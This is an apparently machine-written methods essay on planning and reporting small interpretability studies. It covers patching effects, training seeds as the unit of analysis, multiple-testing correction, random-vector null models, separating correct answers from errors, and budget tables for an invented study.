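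Lucky guesses can make up a large part of the correct cases. If a model knows the answer to 60 percent of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, it scores 80 percent, and a quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Asking each question in both orders, and counting it as correct only if both answers are right, would reduce that share to about 14 percent if the guesses were random, and to zero if the model always guessed the first option. This requirement also removes successes that depend on position. Qwen3VL-2B was correct on 96.7 percent of items in one order and 86.1 percent in the other, but on only 83.8 percent in both.

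To check whether differences in confidence explained the result, Zhao and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the half of the items where the margins for the two kinds of change were most similar. The effect remained positive in all five models. They present it as a sign of sensitivity, not as evidence that the model will fail elsewhere. This caution is appropriate because data from correct choices alone can't show whether the state moves more, less or the same amount when the model is about to make a mistake.

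*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what researchers can miss when they leave out a model's errors. The researchers gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", where the missing verb must agree with "skater" and not with "officers". They edited the representation of the missing word to indicate more strongly that the word was outside the clause "the officers love", which should help BERT choose "is".

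Ravfogel and colleagues found that the helpful edit lowered the probability of an error by at most 2 percentage points across all sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. That probability was originally only 8 percent, so it had little room to fall. The opposite edit raised it by up to 14 points. Among sentences the model originally got wrong, the helpful edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. Researchers who studied only the sentences the model got right would probably have concluded that the edit hardly helps.

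The 16-point change also needs a comparison. When researchers select sentences for a high error probability, that probability has more room to fall than to rise, so almost any disturbance might lower it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that editing random directions had little systematic effect in their main analysis. Researchers who select error cases should repeat that control on those cases.

After filtering, the group can claim that patching this site lowers the logit difference by 0.60 on prompts the model answers correctly. It cannot claim that the site matters for the task in general, that it matters less on errors, or that a weakness at the site causes errors. The abstract should state the filter, and the paper should report how many prompts it removed in each model, because removing half the prompts changes the population far more than removing 3 percent.

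### Few errors, mixed errors and wrong labels

If a model makes no errors, its error-stratum mean is undefined, not zero, and a circuit's agreement with the model on errors is also undefined, not 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both leave such values undefined. With only a few errors, the estimate is very imprecise. If a circuit reproduces 3 of 5 errors, the 95 percent interval for its rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent, compared with 43 to 75 percent for 24 of 40. If one of the five seeds has no errors, the group should report that the difference between strata is based on four models, and give the fifth model's result on correct prompts separately.

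Running more prompts will usually produce more errors, and the group doesn't have to patch every prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested their circuits on all 884 of GPT-2 small's errors but on only 10,000 of the prompts it answered correctly, and weighted the results to account for the sampling. This is a sensible way to study rare errors because unpatched runs take little compute.

Incorrect cases can also fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues created situations in which a model had to apply the first matching rule in a list. JEV made 251 errors in 1,200 attempts. In 125 it skipped the first matching rule for a later one that also matched, in 103 it acted on a fact irrelevant to the rules, and in 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. Most errors by another system, Clef, came from acting on irrelevant facts, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points,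 compared with 8 for JEV. An average over all errors would hide such differences. If the unpatched answers are enough to define the kinds of error, the group should do so before patching. But dividing 40 errors into three kinds leaves about 13 of each, so these results will usually be exploratory.

Finally, some apparent errors may be correct answers scored against wrong labels. Suppose that 2 percent of the labels in the invented study are wrong, or 4 of 200. If the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, about 3 correct answers would count as errors, roughly 8 percent of the error stratum. If its true accuracy is 99 percent, the stratum would contain about 2 real errors and 4 false ones. With true effects of 0.60 on correct answers and −0.40 on errors, the measured effect in that second stratum would be about 0.27, which has the wrong sign.

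Li and colleagues found this pattern in their most accurate system, the reasoning model GPT-6.1. They took the cases where the model read every fact correctly but chose an action marked wrong, and checked each action by computing the shortest remaining plan. In three simulated environments, 34, 64 and 96 percent of those actions were as good as the labelled answer. The invented group can check all 40 errors of each model by hand. It should also check a random sample of the prompts marked correct, because checking only the errors would find wrong labels that lower the model's score but miss those that raise it.

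## How should a small study be planned and written up?

The invented group could avoid most of the problems described so far by making six decisions before it patches anything. The order matters because each decision limits the later ones.

1. Write the claim as it would appear in the abstract, including the estimand. Here it is the mean effect of patching a site, over all models that this training recipe could produce, on these 200 prompts.
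2. Name the independent unit. A claim about new models makes it the training seed. For a claim about one released model, it would be the prompt or the template.
3. Define the strata by each model's unpatched answers, and decide whether to test the difference between them.
4. List the family. The group names four sites in advance and treats any others as exploratory.
5. Choose a null model that a sceptic would take seriously, such as random vectors of the same length.
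6. Calculate the sample sizes, which depend on the unit, the family and the test.

Many groups start from the last step because they already have their models and prompts. That is reasonable if they limit the claim to what those models and prompts can support.

A small study may also have to divide its prompts between several purposes. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a direction to a model's activations changes how often the model proposes harmful actions. The study used 35 scenarios to estimate the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. It kept related scenarios in the same set, with all their translations and repeated responses. The final test had 800 responses per condition, but at most 40 independent units.

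### Dividing the budget between seeds and prompts

Suppose the group expects a standard deviation of 0.15 between seeds, and of 0.4 for both the prompt and residual parts. These planning values are invented and close to those assumed earlier. The variance formula for crossed seeds and prompts then gives

$$\frac{0.15^2}{5}+\frac{0.4^2}{200}+\frac{0.4^2}{5\times 200}=0.0045+0.0008+0.00016\approx 0.0055$$

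| Design | Variance | Standard error | Margin of the 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, 200 prompts | 0.0055 | 0.074 | 0.21 |
| 5 seeds, 400 prompts | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| 10 seeds, 200 prompts | 0.0031 | 0.056 | 0.13 |

Doubling the prompts narrows the margin by less than 5 percent, while doubling the seeds narrows it by 38 percent, partly because the critical t-value falls from 2.78 to 2.26.

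Doubling the prompts and doubling the seeds also differ in how much compute they need. A run is one pass of a model over one prompt. Patching 12 sites takes 14 runs per prompt in each model: one to save the activations from the corrupted prompt, one unpatched and 12 patched. The original design therefore needs 14,000 runs. Doubling either the prompts or the seeds adds another 14,000, but doubling the seeds also requires training five more models.

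If training takes little enough compute, it is better to use more seeds and fewer prompts per seed. Suppose that training one small model takes as much compute as patching 200 prompts in it. Six seeds with 133 prompts each then take about the same compute as five with 200 each, but the margin falls from 0.21 to 0.18.

The drawback is that each model would make about 27 errors instead of 40, and adding prompts helps most when estimating results for errors. If the same variances hold among errors and all the models fail on the same 40 prompts, the variance of the error-stratum mean is 0.0093. Doubling the prompts lowers it to 0.0069, almost as much as doubling the seeds, which lowers it to 0.0067. The planned number of errors matters more than the number of prompts. Bonás and colleagues warn that one of the validation sets they used is less reliable because a Qwen model gave only two harmful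 responses in it, both from one family of scenarios.

The standard deviation across seeds is usually the least certain planning value, because most pilots have too few seeds to estimate it well. Models that other researchers have released with several seeds are a better guide, if they are similar enough to the models in the study. If the true standard deviation were 0.30 instead of 0.15, the variance with five seeds would be 0.019, more than three times the planned figure.

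### Sample sizes after correction

Correcting for many tests raises the number of seeds or null draws a study needs. With 12 tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.0042, so a Monte Carlo test needs at least 239 null draws. A two-sided sign-flip test needs at least nine seeds, because the smallest p-value possible with eight is 0.0078.

A t-test has no such minimum, but it needs a large effect. The table uses the planning values above and assumes the claim is about new models on the same 200 prompts.

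| Tests in the family | Holm's first threshold | Smallest estimate that passes a t-test, 5 seeds | The same, 10 seeds | Fewest seeds for a sign-flip test | Fewest null draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 8 | 79 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 9 | 239 |

These are minimums, and a study that only just meets them will often fail. A site whose true effect equals the smallest passing estimate would pass only about half the time. With nine seeds, all nine effects must have the same sign, but with ten, one small effect can have the opposite sign. With 239 null draws, the observed effect must be larger than every draw, but with 999, it can be smaller than three of them.

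A set of null draws, with one random vector at each of the 12 sites, takes 12,000 runs across the five models, so 239 sets take about 2.9 million runs.

### When the budget is too small

The simplest way to let smaller estimates pass is to test fewer planned sites. With five seeds, naming four sites instead of 12 lowers the smallest passing estimate from 0.40 to 0.29. The group could choose the sites from earlier papers, or from a pilot whose models it won't use again.

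A max-statistic test is another option if the group can run a sixth seed. It accounts for all 12 sites without multiplying the p-value by 12, so its smallest possible p-value with six seeds is 0.031. With so few seeds, the plain mean may be a better statistic than the mean divided by its standard error. If a site has six tiny effects of similar size, a sign flip that gives them all the same sign can produce an enormous ratio, which would hide a real effect at another site. The plain mean works best when the effects at each site vary by similar amounts between seeds.

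A group can also use a few null draws as a baseline without calculating a p-value from them. Mohapatra and Bassett made two controls for each change to a model's activations by shuffling the change's coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length. They subtracted the controls' average effect from the real effect. Two draws can't give a Monte Carlo p-value below one third, but Mohapatra and Bassett estimated uncertainty by resampling groups of prompts instead. In the invented study, the group would estimate it from the variation between seeds.

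If the group lacks the resources for any of this, it can report estimates without claiming significance. It would publish all 12 means with pointwise intervals and every seed's value, and describe the largest mean as a result to test in a later study.

### A published example

*Shared relations, specific choices* studies how three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, pick out the right fact when a prompt states, for example, that Lina is red and Niko is blue. One of its main experiments uses 64 pairs of names, each with eight prompts that vary the two colours and the person asked about. The study averages over everything that belongs to a pair, including the eight prompts, the token positions and three seeds from a calibration step, before resampling pairs. The 512 prompts therefore count as 64 observations. The intervals for the original comparisons come from 2,000 bootstrap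 samples.

The study divides those 21 comparisons into four Holm families of six, three, six and six tests. A single table gives the sample size, effect, interval, raw p-value and adjusted p-value for each comparison, so readers who disagree with the grouping can redo the correction. The adjustment leaves one raw p-value at 0.0124 because it is the largest in its family of three, but would raise it to 0.062 in a single family of 21.

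The intervals also show effects that a one-sided p-value can obscure. In one of the study's GPT-2 comparisons, the predicted effect was positive and the test was one-sided. The measured effect was clearly negative, at −0.019 with an interval from −0.026 to −0.013, but the p-value was 1, which could be misread as no effect.

The later tests, which cover 12 single components, are harder to check because the table gives only adjusted p-values. Ten of the 12 values are 0.00024, the lowest the test could give after correction (12/50,001). These ten effects are clearly distinguishable from zero, but their p-values can't be used to rank them. The later tests also reuse the same 64 pairs of names, so they don't check the results on fresh prompts.

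The study's intervals support claims about new names in these three models. They don't cover new colours or templates, because the training and test sets used the same ones. They also don't cover retrained models, because the three calibration seeds vary only the analysis and there is only one trained copy of each model. The lack of retrained copies matters for one of the study's main results. Strengthening the shared representation of the two facts shifted Qwen towards the right answer and Llama away from it, and both intervals exclude zero. The difference may come from the architecture or training data, but another training run of the same model might also have changed the sign of the effect.

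The tables of effects also don't show whether results differ between correct answers and errors. This is a serious gap, because when the two people had different colours, Qwen and Llama on average scored the wrong colour above the right one. An average over these prompts therefore probably includes many errors. The prompts end with "Now" and a name, which may have led the models to predict a change of colour. The study's supplementary data list every prompt with its group, so other researchers could rerun the models and separate correct answers from errors.

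### The results table

The invented group trained five models and tested four sites it had named in advance. The values for sites B to D are also invented, and they agree with the means and p-values given earlier.

| Site | Effect in seeds 1–5 | Mean (95% interval) | p | Holm p | Correct prompts (160 per seed) | Errors (40 per seed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) | −0.40 (−0.84 to 0.04) |
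| B | 0.19, 0.33, 0.07, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.46) | 0.05 (−0.20 to 0.30) |
| C | 0.12, 0.29, 0.04, 0.38, 0.17 | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.37) | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |
| D | 0.16, 0.07, −0.10, 0.31, 0.06 | 0.10 (−0.09 to 0.29) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.35) | −0.10 (−0.34 to 0.14) |

Below the table, the group reports that subtracting the average effect of random vectors leaves an effect of 0.28 at site A (0.15 to 0.41, Holm-adjusted p = 0.015) and 0.18 at site B (0.07 to 0.29, p = 0.034). It also reports that the difference between correct prompts and errors is significant after correction only at site A, where it is 1.00 (0.69 to 1.31).

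Because the seeds are in the same order in every row, readers can also compare sites within each model. Site A is 0.15 higher than site B on average, with a paired t-interval from 0.11 to 0.19.

The methods paragraph can be short:

> We trained five models with different seeds and patched only four sites, all chosen before any patching, on the same 200 prompts. The effect is the unpatched minus the patched logit difference, averaged over prompts within each model. The training seed is the unit of analysis (n = 5). We report pointwise 95% t-intervals and p-values from two-sided t-tests, with Holm's correction across the four sites. These results generalize to new models trained with the same recipe, but not to new prompts. We split each model's prompts once, by whether its unpatched answer was correct, and tested the difference in effect between the two groups at each site as a second family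 of four tests. As a null model, we added two random vectors at each site, each with the same length as the change made by patching, and tested the difference between the patching effect and their average effect as a third family.

The sentence about new models and prompts is easy to leave out, but readers can't infer that information from the numbers. Bonás and colleagues include a similar sentence, explaining that their intervals treat the fitted interventions and observed labels as fixed. The intervals therefore don't show how much the results would change with a direction estimated from other scenarios.

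### A supported conclusion and an overstated one

These results support this conclusion: "In models trained with our recipe, patching site A or site B lowers the logit difference on our prompts more than random changes of the same size do. At site A, the effect is larger on prompts the model answers correctly than on prompts it answers incorrectly."

"We have found where language models store the answer" would overstate the results. The group studied one small architecture and one training recipe, not language models in general. "Where" implies a single place, but two of the four sites tested passed, and the group didn't test the other eight. "Store" describes a mechanism, whereas patching shows only that changing the activation changes the output. The sentence also leaves out the result for errors, where site A may work against the correct answer.

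Nor should the group conclude that site C has no effect, since its interval includes effects as large as 0.37.

### The minimum report and useful additions

With four sites, the main study requires five trained models and six runs per prompt in each model, or 6,000 runs. Most of the information readers need can be reported without additional runs or trained models.

| | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| **Minimum report** | |
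| Estimand, independent unit and a list of every test and scan | None |
| Each seed's value, the interval, and raw and adjusted p-values | None |
| Results for correct prompts and errors, with counts | None |
| Two random vectors at each site | 8,000 runs |
| **Useful additions** | |
| Patching in the opposite direction (denoising) | 4,000 runs |
| Another 200 prompts | 6,000 runs |
| A sixth seed | 1 trained model and 1,200 runs |
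| A test of site A in five new models | 5 trained models and 3,000 runs |
| A Monte Carlo p-value at each site, from 79 draws | 316,000 runs |

The null model is the only part of the minimum that requires new runs, and it more than doubles the total number of runs. A group that can't run it at every site should at least run it at the sites named in the abstract.

Of the possible additions, training five new models would most strengthen a claim about the training recipe. If that is too expensive, another 200 prompts would double the number of errors and make the results for incorrect cases more precise. The Monte Carlo test would add little here because the group already has a comparison with random vectors that uses the variation between seeds.

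The group can also release a file of all 4,000 individual effects, labelled by seed, site, prompt and whether the unpatched answer was correct. This requires no new runs and would let readers choose a different family of tests, resample by template or calculate the strata differently.
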